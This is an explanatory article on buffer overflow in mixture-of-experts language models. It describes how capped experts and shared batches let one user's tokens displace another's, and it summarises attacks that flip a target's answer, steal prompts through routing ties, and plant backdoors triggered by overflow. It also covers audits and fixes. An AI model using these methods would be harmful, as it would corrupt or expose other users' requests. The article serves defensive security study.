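# Buffer overflow in mixture-of-experts models: how one user's tokens can displace another's

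## How experts, capacity limits and shared batches make users compete

Buffer overflow in a mixture-of-experts model is a serving weakness that lets one user's text change the answer another user receives. It can arise when the model sends each piece of text to only a few of its many sub-networks, each sub-network takes a limited number of pieces per pass, and the operator runs several users' requests in the same pass. One user's text can then take places that another user's text would have filled. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy setting that an attacker can cause this deliberately. The name comes from an older software bug in which a program writes past the end of a memory buffer. Here the buffer is a queue in front of a sub-network, and pieces that arrive once it is full skip that sub-network instead of overwriting other memory.

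### Tokens, experts and the router

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that its layers update in turn. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers let the tokens of one request exchange information, and feed-forward layers then process each token separately. In a dense model, each feed-forward layer has one network that processes every token. In some of these layers, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single network with several parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

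A small network, the router, makes the selection. For every token it computes a gate score for each expert, and the layer uses only the k experts with the highest scores (top-k selection). Hayes and colleagues write the output of an MoE layer for a token z as

MoE(z) = g₁(z)·e₁(z) + g₂(z)·e₂(z) + … + gₙ(z)·eₙ(z)

where n is the number of experts, eᵢ(z) is what expert i computes from the token, and gᵢ(z) is the weight the router gives that expert. All but k of the weights are zero, so the model can skip the other experts altogether. Many implementations rescale the k remaining weights so that they add up to one. The saving is large. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer and k = 2, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion of them for any one token.

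The token z is the only token in the formula. Other users' tokens can affect the result only through the way operators run such models.

### Why strangers share a batch

A processor must fetch a network's weights from memory before applying them, and the fetch takes as long for one token as for a thousand. Serving requests one at a time would leave expensive processors idle during these fetches. Providers therefore collect requests, often from unrelated users, into a batch and process them in one pass.

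MoE models strengthen this incentive. Brown University's lecture slides *Efficient Mixture of Experts Models* argue that throughput rises with the number of tokens each expert handles per pass. But an MoE layer spreads its tokens across experts, so with eight experts and k = 2, each expert receives on average a quarter of the batch. To give each expert as many tokens as a dense layer would process, the operator needs a batch four times as large, which usually means including more users.

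In principle, this pooling doesn't change a request's answer in a dense model, apart from small rounding differences. The main operation is matrix multiplication, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that, mathematically, the result for one element of a batch should not depend on the other elements or on how many there are. The same is true of an MoE model without a limit on its experts, but a limit can make one request's answer depend on the others in the batch.

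### The cap on each expert

Routers do not naturally spread tokens evenly. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Google used to train a 600-billion-parameter translation model. It warns that plain top-k selection sends most training tokens to a few experts and leaves the rest barely trained. The imbalance also slows processing, because large models place different experts on different processors (expert parallelism), and the other processors must wait for the busiest one.

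Hardware is another reason for capacity limits. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes a model designed for Google's TPU chips, which require the size of every array to be set before the program runs. The router assigns tokens to experts only while the program is running, so the designer has to reserve a fixed number of places per expert in advance, pad the unused ones with zeros, and handle any excess tokens.

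That fixed number is the expert capacity. Hayes and colleagues, who call it the buffer capacity limit, take their formula from Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, a work on image recognition:

Bₑ = round(k · C · B · T / n)

Bₑ is the expert capacity, B the number of requests in the batch, T the number of tokens in each request, k the number of experts per token and n the number of experts in the layer. C is the capacity factor, which Hayes and colleagues call capacity slack. k·B·T is the number of assignments the router makes, and dividing it by n gives the load each expert would have if the assignments were spread evenly. C scales that load up or down.

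Take a batch of 8 requests with 12 tokens each, in a layer with 8 experts and k = 2. The batch holds 96 tokens, the router makes 192 assignments, and the even load is 24 per expert. An expert capacity of 38, the setting Hayes and colleagues used in their main demonstration, is 38/24 of the even load, so C is about 1.6. Other values of C give the same batch quite different prospects:

| Capacity factor C | Expert capacity | Places across all 8 experts | What happens to the 192 assignments |
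|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 152 | At least 40 go unserved, however even the load |
| 1 | 24 | 192 | All find a place only if the load is perfectly even |
| 1.6 | 38 | 304 | Some go unserved once any expert attracts more than 38 |
| 4 | 96 | 768 | All find a place, whatever the router does |

Below C = 1, there are fewer places than assignments, so some assignments must be dropped. At C = n/k, which is 4 here, the formula gives each expert a capacity of B·T, enough for every token in the batch. No expert can overflow at this capacity, because a token's k choices are k different experts, so no expert receives the same token twice. But as the table shows, this setting provides 768 places for 192 assignments, leaving three quarters of the places empty.

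The safe value also rises with the number of experts. Fedus and colleagues benchmarked models with 128 experts and k = 1, for which the safe value of C is 128. They tested values from 1 to 2 and got the best trade-off between speed and quality at the low end. Riquelme and colleagues trained with 32 experts, k = 2 and C = 1.05, where the safe value would be 16. Designers who use a cap have tended to set it where overflow is possible and rely on the router to make it rare. They train the router with an auxiliary loss, a penalty that is smallest when tokens spread evenly across experts. Fedus and colleagues report that typically fewer than 1% of tokens then overflowed in their own training runs, but a single batch can overflow more if the router favours the same expert for many of its tokens.

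Some models have no cap at all. The default implementation of Mixtral sets none, and its users do not compete for places.

### First come, first served

With a cap in place, the system needs a rule for who gets in. The common one in the early work is first-come routing, which Hayes and colleagues call vanilla routing. It runs as follows:

1. The router computes gate scores for every token in the batch.
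2. The system goes through the tokens in batch order and sends each to its highest-scoring expert, provided that expert still has a free place. A counter for each expert records how many places are gone. If the expert is full, the token loses that assignment.
3. After the last token the system returns to the start of the batch and handles all second choices in the same way, using whatever places remain. With larger k it repeats the round for third choices and so on.

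Some implementations redirect a token to another expert with room instead of dropping the assignment, but Hayes and colleagues drop it in their experiments. GShard divides the batch into groups and gives each group its own share of every expert's capacity, so a token can lose its place only to tokens in its own group.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the rule with a minimal example. Two requests, A and B, have two tokens each. There are two experts, each with a capacity of two tokens, and the router scores expert 1 highest for all four tokens. A comes first in the batch, so its tokens fill expert 1. B's tokens lose their assignments, even though expert 2 is unused. If A is replaced by a request whose tokens go to expert 2, both of B's tokens reach expert 1, and the model computes something different for B even though B has not changed. This is cross-request dependence, which means that the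 output for one request can change with the other requests in its batch.

A request's position in the batch matters a lot under this rule, and the last request is the most exposed to overflow. But being first does not fully protect a request when k is greater than one, because the system assigns all first choices before any second choices. Suppose A's first token has expert 1 as its first choice and expert 2 as its second, while both of B's tokens have expert 2 as their first choice. B's tokens fill expert 2, so A's token loses its second expert even though B comes later in the batch.

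### What a dropped token loses

A dropped token stays in the user's prompt. Transformers have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so if no expert processes the token, the layer adds nothing and the token's vector passes to the next layer unchanged.

With k = 2, a token can also lose just one of its two experts. In GShard's algorithm, the remaining expert keeps the weight it had before the drop, so the token receives a smaller update than intended. The update disappears entirely only when both experts are full.

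The disturbance spreads to later layers. The next attention layer mixes the altered vector into other tokens of the same request. The next router then scores altered vectors and may pick different experts for them, which changes the queues at that layer too. By the last layer, where the model computes the probabilities for the next word, the effect of one lost place may have grown or faded.

Indirect evidence suggests that many drops have no visible effect and that the effect depends on the layer where the drop occurs. Riquelme and colleagues took trained image models and replaced one router at a time with a random one. This hurt performance little in early layers and more in the last ones. The evidence is indirect because the experiment used random experts rather than missing ones, and image classifiers rather than language models.

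### Who noticed the dependence before 2024

The designers of these systems knew that tokens competed, but wrote about it as a question of speed and model quality. Riquelme and colleagues came closest to describing the effect between inputs. They proposed ranking tokens by gate score instead of batch position, and noted that different images may receive different amounts of computation because tokens from all the images in a batch compete. They saw this as an advantage because it let the model skip uninformative patches of background. When one party owns the whole batch, this competition doesn't harm any other user.

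In August 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposing an alternative design, Soft MoE, described how this competition affects reproducibility. When tokens from different sequences share a group and compete for places, a capacity-limited MoE model is deterministic for the batch but not for the individual sequence. The same request may therefore get a different answer when the other requests in its batch change.

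That month the developer Sherman Chann used this idea to explain why OpenAI's GPT-4 gave varying answers to identical prompts even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next token. He hypothesised that GPT-4 was a sparse MoE model and that other users' requests in the batch changed its routing. The evidence, as summarised in Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), was that GPT-4's answers varied substantially more than those of other OpenAI models. According to 机器之心's *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?*, a Chinese report on Chann's post, OpenAI's technical staff were asked about the variation at a developer round table and said that they were puzzled too and suspected bugs or floating-point effects.

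This remains a hypothesis. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's architecture, including whether its experts had a cap, and greater variation could have several causes. Thinking Machines later gave an explanation that requires no cap and also applies to dense models, in which the rounding of intermediate results changes with batch size, and batch size changes with server load. Both causes can operate at the same time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises, lists them separately, with MoE routing and capacity limits as a further reason that results depend on what else the server is processing.

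## What Hayes et al. demonstrated, and under what assumptions

Hayes and colleagues used this dependence to build an attack. Their short paper, dated 8 February 2024, later appeared at the NeurIPS 2024 workshop on Safe Generative AI. They compare today's shared AI hardware with early time-sharing computers, whose operators had to add isolation between users to protect each person's data. They asked whether users who share a batch face a similar problem.

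### What the attacker can see and control

The experiments give the attacker a great deal of control over the batch, which holds eight requests of twelve tokens each. The attacker writes seven of them, and the eighth is the target, whose answer the attacker tries to spoil. The attacker also sets the order and always puts the target last, where first-come routing makes its tokens most likely to be displaced. The same target request appears in the attacker's batch on every attempt. After each attempt, the attacker sees the probability the model gives to every possible next token.

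The attack assumes less about the model. Its experts must have limited capacity, and the system must fill them by first-come routing. Hayes and colleagues consider this realistic because many MoE models are trained and run this way. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or the router's decisions, so security researchers call this a black-box attack. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) uses the term for attackers who can query a system but know little or nothing about its internals.

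This black-box attacker's search still relies on the output scores for the target's request, but a customer of a commercial service normally sees only the responses to their own requests. An attacker could instead prepare the text on a private copy of the model, but would then have to know or guess the target's prompt.

Seven requests out of eight is more than the attacker needs to fill an expert. In the main experiment each expert has 38 places. Four attacker requests hold 48 tokens, enough to fill an expert on their own. Three hold 36, so other users' tokens would have to take the last two places. Hayes and colleagues did not test these smaller shares, so their results don't show how quickly the attack weakens as the attacker's share of the batch shrinks.

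### How the search works

The attack tries to reduce a single number, the lead of the correct next token over its strongest rival:

L = p(correct token) − p(most likely other token)

The model's most likely next token is correct while L is positive and wrong once L falls below zero. The attacker doesn't choose which wrong token replaces the correct one, because the formula always uses whichever rival is strongest at that moment.

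Hayes and colleagues lowered L by random search, one of the simplest methods available. They began with 84 tokens drawn at random from Mixtral's vocabulary of 32,000, ran the batch and computed L. They then randomly replaced five tokens in each of the seven attacker requests, 35 of the 84, and ran the batch again. They kept the new text if L reached a new low and otherwise went back to the best text so far. They repeated this for 1,000 iterations.

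This procedure never changes the target's own words, so the attacker's text can change L, apart from rounding effects, only by taking buffer slots that the target's tokens would have used.

### One displaced token

Hayes and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8×7B, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Mixtral does not limit the number of tokens per expert by default, so they added first-come routing and a capacity of 38 tokens per expert, in a batch of 96. They checked that these changes alone did not alter the model's answer to the target prompt. They warned that such a small capacity would almost certainly harm the model's output on longer text.

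The target prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". The model's most likely next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%, followed by "1" with about 20%. Hayes and colleagues attribute the low probability of "2" to using a base model and a prompt without worked examples.

When the search began, the second of the eight experts was already full, with 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the target's making up its 38. By iteration 60, the search had found a text that put a 38th attacker token there. The target's token lost its place, and "1" became the most likely next token. Hayes and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to this loss and the routing changes that followed in later layers.

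Two features of the set-up made the attack easier than the result alone suggests. The first was the starting load. Random text had already sent 37 of the attacker's 84 tokens to the second expert, compared with 21 if they had spread evenly, so the search only had to add one more.

The other is the correct answer's narrow lead, about six percentage points on the quoted probabilities. The published plot of the run suggests that the lead was nearer four points once the attacker's random text was in the batch, and that "1" finished about one point ahead. A shift of roughly five points was enough to reverse this answer, but it would not change the answer to a prompt where the correct token leads by fifty points.

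The same search failed against the default Mixtral, which has no capacity limit, and this is strong evidence that limited capacity caused the error. The evidence that a single token was responsible is weaker. Mixtral has 32 layers with eight experts in each, and Hayes and colleagues follow only one of those experts in their account of the main run. They do not report a run in which they dropped only that token and left all other routing unchanged, so other displaced tokens may have contributed.

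### Other sums

An attacker who must tailor text to one known prompt poses a limited threat. Hayes and colleagues therefore took the text they had optimised against "1+1=" and placed it in a batch with two other sums. They expected similar prompts to use similar experts, so text that blocks an expert for one sum might also block it for another.

| Sum | Answer before | Answer with the attacker's text | Change in the correct token's probability |
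|---|---|---|---|
| 2+2 | 4 | 4 | −1.5% |
| 4+4 | 8 | 4 | −1.8% |

The probability of the correct token fell by almost the same amount in both cases, but only one answer became wrong. The outcomes probably differed because of how close the next most likely token was in probability. "8" must initially have been only slightly more likely than "4", unless the probability of "4" rose sharply at the same time.

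If the effect held more widely, an attacker could prepare text in advance that blocks the experts a model tends to use for arithmetic or translation, and then disturb any requests of that kind in the same batch. Hayes and colleagues raise this possibility but call their evidence anecdotal. It comes from two prompts that differ from the original only in their digits, which is too little to establish how far the effect extends.

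### The target's place in the batch

The researchers then repeated the search with the target first in the batch instead of last. This time the model's answer remained correct.

If the target is at the front, the first choices of its twelve tokens always fit, since each expert has 38 places. Only its second choices are at risk, because the system places them after the first choices of all 84 attacker tokens.

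The attack failed because 1,000 random changes didn't produce a text that displaced enough second choices to alter the answer, but such a text may still exist.

### How much room each expert needs

Hayes and colleagues also ran the search at six levels of expert capacity, again with "1+1=" as the target. Dividing each capacity by the attacker's 84 tokens gives the fraction of those tokens the attacker would have to send to one expert to fill it alone.

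| Capacity factor C | Expert capacity | Share of attacker's tokens needed to fill one expert | Did the search cause an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 | 23% | Yes |
| 1.6 | 38 | 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 48 | 57% | No |
| 2.4 | 58 | 69% | No |
| 3.2 | 77 | 92% | No |
| 4 | 96 | Impossible | No |

The attack became harder as capacity grew, but only C = 4 makes overflow impossible. At C = 2, the attacker's 84 tokens could in principle fill all 48 places in an expert and leave none for the target. That would take 57% of the attacker's tokens, which is not very far above the 44% that the random text in the main run had already placed in one expert.

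Later work gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RepetitionCurse* that simple, unnatural text can concentrate Mixtral's routing on a few experts without any compute-heavy search. However, their prompts had at least 100 tokens, the attacker could not choose which experts filled up, and the harm they measured was delay.

The attack's success at C = 0.8 is less informative than its success at 1.6, because at 0.8 some expert assignments are dropped regardless of what the inputs contain, and a request at the end of the batch is likely to lose some of its experts. Hayes and colleagues report checking the model's answer without an attack at a capacity of 38, but they don't report doing so at 19.

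### Denying an expert without taking the service down

In a further test, Hayes and colleagues made displacing the target's tokens the goal, rather than a way to cause a wrong answer as in the attacks on sums. They set the capacity to 20 tokens and chose the third expert in the first MoE layer. Instead of L, the search minimised the number of the target's tokens that this expert processed. The expert processed six of the target's twelve tokens at the start, and the search displaced all six within 28 iterations.

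This attacker needs more access than the first one, because counting the tokens in an expert requires seeing inside the model. The attack is therefore white-box, at least while the attacker prepares the text. The low capacity also helped, since the attacker's 84 tokens, spread evenly, would come to 21 per expert, one more than an expert could take. The attacker still had to direct enough of them to the chosen expert ahead of the target's tokens, and random search did this quickly.

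Hayes and colleagues call the attack that produces a wrong answer to "1+1=" an integrity attack, and the attack that denies the target an expert an availability attack. NIST draws a similar distinction in its definitions for predictive AI systems. An integrity violation makes a system perform wrongly in a way that serves the attacker, and an availability breakdown disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to it. The wrong answer fits NIST's definition of an integrity violation well. Denying an expert does not fit neatly under availability, because the service stays up and the target still receives a response, produced without some of the computation that the router had selected. A monitor that tracks only outages would therefore miss this attack.

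*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona et al., 2024), a follow-up by the same three researchers and Nicholas Carlini, uses the terms more loosely. It calls the earlier result a denial-of-service attack because the attack degrades the quality of the target's responses. The distinction matters to an operator choosing what to measure, because a wrong answer is visible in the output but a denied expert may not change the output at all. The denial-of-expert test reports only which tokens were displaced, so it does not show whether the loss of six tokens damaged the answer.

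### How far the evidence goes

The experiments show that in a capacity-limited model with first-come routing, one party's text can make another party's answer wrong, and that a crude search can find such text in about 60 attempts. An operator of a system with these two features can't assume that requests in a batch are isolated from one another.

The experiments give little evidence of how often an attack would succeed. They cover one model and three short sums, and the paper reports a single outcome for each setting, not a success rate over repeated searches. Each test also covers only one next token, while a chatbot's reply usually contains many. After reading the prompt, the model generates these one at a time, so each request then contributes far fewer tokens to a pass. Hayes and colleagues did not test whether an attack could continue during generation, or whether a model could recover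 later in a longer answer after one token was disturbed.

Some later descriptions go further than these results. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, a 2025 paper on models with deliberately planted leaks, credits Hayes and colleagues and the follow-up by Yona and colleagues with showing that isolation fails in some widely used MoE architectures. Both teams used Mixtral, which is widely used, but they first replaced its routing with a rule that made requests compete, and neither team attacked a live service.

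Hayes and colleagues called their work a proof of concept in a toy setting and wrote that it was unclear whether such attacks pose a practical risk to deployed models. They considered their search extremely inefficient, so a capable attacker may be able to do more than their failed attacks suggest. Their first proposal for further work was to develop attacks that use gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect L, so that operators could learn how bad the worst case is.

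Hayes et al. also suggested dropping tokens at each MoE layer, or sending them to random experts, and measuring how much the output varies. If a model's answers barely change, an attacker gains little from displacing tokens. He, Cai and colleagues (2025) have since published a related measurement, without an attacker, in *Capacity-Aware Inference*. Dropping tokens in first-come order lowered the average score across eight benchmarks from 64.0 with no capacity limit to 60.8 at C = 2 and 55.1 at C = 1.5. Overflow can therefore lower performance on ordinary text even at C = 2, where the random search against "1+1=" had failed.

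Other routing rules also needed study, since each may balance performance and security differently. Yona and colleagues studied expert choice routing, in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. They too let the attacker control the batch order and return to the same target repeatedly, and they acknowledged that these capabilities were unrealistic.

Hayes and colleagues thought that the usual training penalty for uneven loads might make a model more robust, because each expert would learn to handle tokens from a broad range of topics. If a token lost its place with one expert, another might then process it nearly as well. The researchers did not test this idea or any instruction-tuned models, which they expected to be more common in security-sensitive uses such as coding assistants.

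## How to check whether a serving system is exposed

An operator can answer most of this from configuration files and code, before running any test. Four questions, taken in order, narrow it down:

1. Does the system limit how many tokens an expert may process when it serves requests, and over which tokens does it count?
2. Do different users' tokens fall into the same count?
3. When an expert is full, which rule decides whose token loses its place?
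4. How much of a batch could one customer fill, both while the system reads prompts and while it generates answers?

A "no" to question 1 or 2 rules out the overflow that Hayes and colleagues demonstrated, but some newer routing methods let requests in the same batch affect one another even when experts have no capacity limit.

### Is there a cap, and what does it count?

A single line of configuration can set the cap. AWS's *Deep dive*, a guide to running MoE models on Amazon's AI chips, documents a parameter named capacity_factor. Setting it to "None", which AWS recommends for inference, sends every token to the experts the router chose for it. Any value above zero gives each expert a fixed capacity, and the system drops tokens beyond that limit. The guide's example of a capped layer has 128 experts, eight experts per token and a capacity factor of 1.25.

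In that example, perfectly even routing would send each expert 6.25% of the tokens in the count, and a capacity factor of 1.25 gives it room for only about 7.8%. The capacity factor would have to reach n/k, which is 16 here, to make overflow impossible.

An operator can add an expert capacity to a model that normally has none, as Hayes and colleagues did with Mixtral, so the model's name isn't enough to tell whether a system is exposed. Fixed array sizes aren't enough either. Amazon's chips require them, a constraint that was one of the original reasons for expert capacity, but AWS has a dropless method that works within it. The method splits each expert's tokens into fixed-size blocks and reserves enough blocks for the most uneven load possible. A block size in the configuration is therefore not an expert capacity.

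If there is a cap, the tester next has to find out whether the system counts tokens over the whole batch, over the part of the batch on one processor, or within a single request. Only a count within a single request keeps users from competing. If the count is per processor, a request competes with the others on its processor, so a test has to put the competing requests on the same processor.

*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open-source serving engine SGLang padded batches of seven requests to eight, and that the filler token activated more additional experts than a real eighth token would have. In a system that caps how many tokens each expert accepts, filler could also displace users' tokens unless the router ignores it.

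### Do different users share the count?

Reserving a deployment for one customer stops customers from competing with each other, but that customer's own users may still compete. For example, a company that runs a public chatbot on a private server batches requests from strangers together. If the scheduler is supposed to keep customers in separate batches, the operator should check that it also does so when traffic is light, since it could then merge their requests to fill a half-empty batch.

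### Which rule decides who loses a place?

Under first-come routing, batch order determines which tokens are dropped when an expert overflows, so an attacker gains by being ahead of the target in the batch. Score-based dropping, which Riquelme and colleagues proposed, ranks tokens by gate score instead. This removes most of the attacker's advantage, because the attacker then needs tokens that outscore the target's at that expert. Neither rule affects requests until an expert overflows.

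With expert choice routing, tokens always compete for space, because each expert fills its entire capacity with its highest-scoring tokens. That capacity follows the same formula as before, except that the average number of experts per token replaces k · C. The number of experts that process a given token, which can be zero, depends on how it ranks against everyone else's tokens.

Yona and colleagues showed that ranking tokens by score does not isolate users from one another. When two tokens had identical scores and an expert had one place left, the GPU sorting routine they used broke the tie by batch order. An attacker who correctly guesses the next token of another user's prompt creates such a tie, and the attacker's own output then depends on which request comes first. A wrong guess does not have this effect, so the attacker can confirm a prompt one token at a time.

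The attacker controlled the batch order and had a recurring target, as in the earlier attack, but also had a copy of the model. The demonstration used only the first two layers of Mixtral, with expert choice routing in place of the original router and router values rounded to five digits to make ties more likely. The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, spelled out letter by letter, and the attacker had only 27 characters to choose from. The attack recovered 996 of the words, using about 100 queries to the target model per token.

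The attacker has to do far more computation on their own copy of the model, because the method considers every combination of experts that a token might have passed through. That is 65,536 (2^16) combinations for two layers of eight experts, and 2^256 for Mixtral's full 32 layers. Yona and colleagues considered the attack currently infeasible against real systems. They also described a variant that avoids this search and checks a complete guessed prompt with two queries, which could matter where prompts follow a known template.

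"Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts" demonstrates the leak only for expert choice routing, but suggests that other rules under which requests compete may have similar leaks. Score-based dropping, like expert choice routing, has to break ties, so an operator should assume that it makes displacement harder but does not isolate users from one another.

### How much of a batch can one customer fill?

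Exposure differs between reading a prompt and generating a reply. During prompt processing, a request contributes every token of its prompt, so one long document can outweigh many short questions. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used two common test sets, one of chats with prompts averaging 304 tokens and one of scientific articles with prompts averaging 7,017. One average article in a batch with 15 average chats would supply 61% of the tokens. That article would fill an expert in AWS's example layer by itself if about 13% of its tokens went there, roughly twice the even share.

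During generation, each request normally contributes one token per pass, so the same customer's share falls to one in sixteen. That is not necessarily safe, because with 16 tokens the capacity formula gives each expert in the example layer 1.25 places, which rounds to one. A single earlier token can then fill an expert and displace a later token routed to it.

A cap this tight would also hurt users when there is no attacker. Oncescu and colleagues calculate that if 16 tokens each choose eight experts, even routing would send them to about 82 of 128 experts. If each expert had one place, about 46 of the 128 token-to-expert assignments would fail. An operator who keeps a cap during generation should therefore check the smallest capacity the code allows as well as the capacity factor.

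Serving engines can also split long prompts into chunks and process them alongside other users' generation steps. One pass may then hold thousands of tokens from one user and a single token from each of the others. The limits to check are the chunk size and the number of requests one user can run at once.

### Batch-aware routing without a cap

Even in a dropless system, other requests in the batch can affect which experts a request uses. Fetching expert weights from memory takes up much of the generation time, and it takes longer when the batch needs more distinct experts. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce the number of distinct experts by choosing them for the batch as a whole.

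Opportunistic Expert Activation (OEA), a method from Oncescu and colleagues, lets each token keep its first few choices of expert regardless of the batch. It fills the token's remaining places with experts already loaded into memory for other tokens' first few choices. On Qwen3-30B, where a token normally uses eight experts, keeping each token's first three choices cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39% without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

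An additional neighbour can do little direct harm under this rule, because it can only add to the set of loaded experts. Each token's extra experts still come from that set in the order its router ranks them, so a newly loaded expert can replace an extra only if the router ranks it higher. An attacker could instead fill the batch with text that uses very few experts, leaving the target with few useful extras. The possible damage depends on how many choices the operator guarantees. With three guaranteed choices, the larger Qwen3-235B scored 63.4 on a coding benchmark with extras and 5.7 without them. With five, it scored 66.1 with extras and 53.5 without.

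*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) adds up every token's gate scores for each expert, loads the experts with the highest totals and restricts all tokens to those experts. The number of loaded experts is fixed, so one customer's tokens could raise some experts' totals and displace an expert that another customer's tokens need. An optional first step reserves a place for each token's top expert, so other tokens can't displace it.

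Running without the reservation can lower scores substantially. In batches that mixed four benchmarks, one setting without it scored 63.3 on competition mathematics, compared with 87.5 under ordinary routing, although another setting without it scored 86.7. These figures measure the effect of losing experts, but not how easily an attacker could cause the loss.

*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) also fixes the number of experts per batch. It ranks each expert by how much the layer's output would change without it, summed over all tokens. No token is guaranteed a particular expert, and the paper's worked example leaves out two experts that were some token's first choice. A token whose expert is missing goes to its next choice among those loaded. With ten of Qwen3-30B's 128 experts loaded for a batch of 16, the average score over eight benchmarks fell from 82.5 to 76.4. With 16 loaded,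 it was 82.5.

XShare and BASE could therefore let one request take an expert from another. BASE may be more exposed because its sum doesn't limit how much a single token can contribute, whereas normalised gate scores give every token the same total weight. This is an inference from the selection rules, since neither team tested a hostile user. Like OEA, both methods act only during generation, when an attacker has few tokens in each pass and can influence them only through what the model writes.

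### Testing for dependence

A test should follow the reading, because code does not always behave as its documentation describes. The tester runs the same request repeatedly at temperature 0, changing only the other requests in the batch and the request's position among them. The other requests should include ordinary traffic and repetitive text that sends many tokens to the same few experts, and the tested request should appear at the front, middle and end of the batch. At every layer, the system should log which experts processed each of the request's tokens and which assignments it dropped. The tester then compares the probabilities of the output tokens across runs, since these can change even when the text does not.

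*DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind with 26 comparisons. Fourteen change the neighbours, four move the request within the batch, six change how much of the prompt comes from a cache, and two repeat the same batch as a control. Each checks whether the log-probabilities of the first 16 output tokens match bit for bit.

A mismatch alone does not prove overflow, because batch size also affects the order in which GPU programs, called kernels, add numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. To measure how much this matters, Xin and colleagues gave SGLang 1,319 school mathematics problems at different loads. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, a dense model that has no experts to overflow, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16.

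A single run can also mislead. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt in five different batches and at first got two distinct replies from a dense model and four from an MoE model. Five repeats of the experiment gave one distinct reply from the dense model and two from the MoE model. A second dense model also gave two, and a second MoE model averaged 3.8. Verma did not log which experts the tokens used, so the results cannot separate the effects of routing from those of rounding.

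One easy control is to keep the batch's shape constant, with the same number and lengths of requests, and change only the neighbours' content. Gond and colleagues found that most kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch of a given shape. The control is imperfect in an MoE layer because the neighbours' content determines how many tokens each expert receives, which can change the shape of the expert's calculation.

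Batch-invariant kernels are a stricter control. They add up each request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch. SGLang and vLLM, another widely used engine, both offer modes built on them. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings, which is tolerable in a test. Their own system, DETENT, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

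These kernels cannot cure overflow. As Xin and colleagues state, the guarantee assumes that each output is mathematically a function of its own input, and a shared expert capacity breaks that assumption. With rounding out of the way, however, any remaining difference must have another cause, which the routing log can help to identify:

| Output with batch-invariant kernels | Routing log for the fixed request | Likely cause of differences |
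|---|---|---|
| Identical in every batch | No dropped assignments | Rounding, if outputs differed in normal mode |
| Varies | Drops in some batches | Expert capacity |
| Varies | No drops, but experts other than the router's top choices | Batch-aware routing |
| Varies | No drops and the router's top choices throughout | Another shared quantity |

Some systems use a scale to compress numbers to eight bits. If the engine computes one scale from the whole batch, a request with extreme values changes how the numbers in every other request are rounded. The tester should look at the earliest layer where two runs differ, because that difference may have caused the later ones.

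### Batch size and hidden behaviour

Tests need batches as large as those in production. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers built with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a small pattern in the image triggers. A later MoE layer cancels the backdoor unless overflow stops its experts from processing all their tokens. The backdoor worked on fewer than 9% of images with the pattern in batches of up to 32 images, and on 76–87% in batches of 128. Four standard detection methods failed to find it when run on batches of 32.

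With a constant capacity factor, expert capacity grows in step with the batch, so larger batches did not cause the overflow by themselves. The attacker in this scenario publishes the model with code that lowers the capacity factor from about 0.8 to 0.3 as batches grow and drops the highest-scoring tokens first. An auditor should read the code that assigns tokens to experts and, as Zou and colleagues recommend, vary both batch size and capacity. They left language models to future work.

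A proof can cover every possible batch, while tests cover only a sample. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes how attackers can edit a model's structure so that a request containing a trigger can copy or replace another user's output. It also provides an open-source checker that traces data through the model's graph of operations to prove that no user's input can affect another user's result. A scan of models on the sharing site Hugging Face found more than 200 that accidentally leaked between requests through compression scales computed while the model runs.

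An MoE layer whose cap spans several users should fail such a proof, because one user's tokens can affect another's output. A pass covers only the graph. It assumes that the server handles batching and stored state correctly and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. If an engine assigns tokens to experts in custom code outside the graph, the operator still has to test that code with real batches.

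## Which fixes work, and what each one costs

An operator can stop users from competing for places in the buffer by removing the shared limit, which works whatever an attacker sends. Most other measures keep the limit and make the competition harder to exploit, so they work only if attackers can't find a way around them.

### Removing the limit or splitting it between users

An attacker can't overflow an expert's buffer if the expert has no capacity limit, or one as large as the whole batch. This is why the search by Hayes and colleagues failed against the default Mixtral. Output quality doesn't suffer either, because every token reaches all the experts it is routed to.

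A server that reserves a fixed number of places for every expert must fill the unused ones with padding, while dropless code that works in blocks needs much less padding. With either method, the server can still slow down when many tokens choose the same expert, and a token's output can still depend on other tokens in the batch if the model chooses experts for the batch as a whole.

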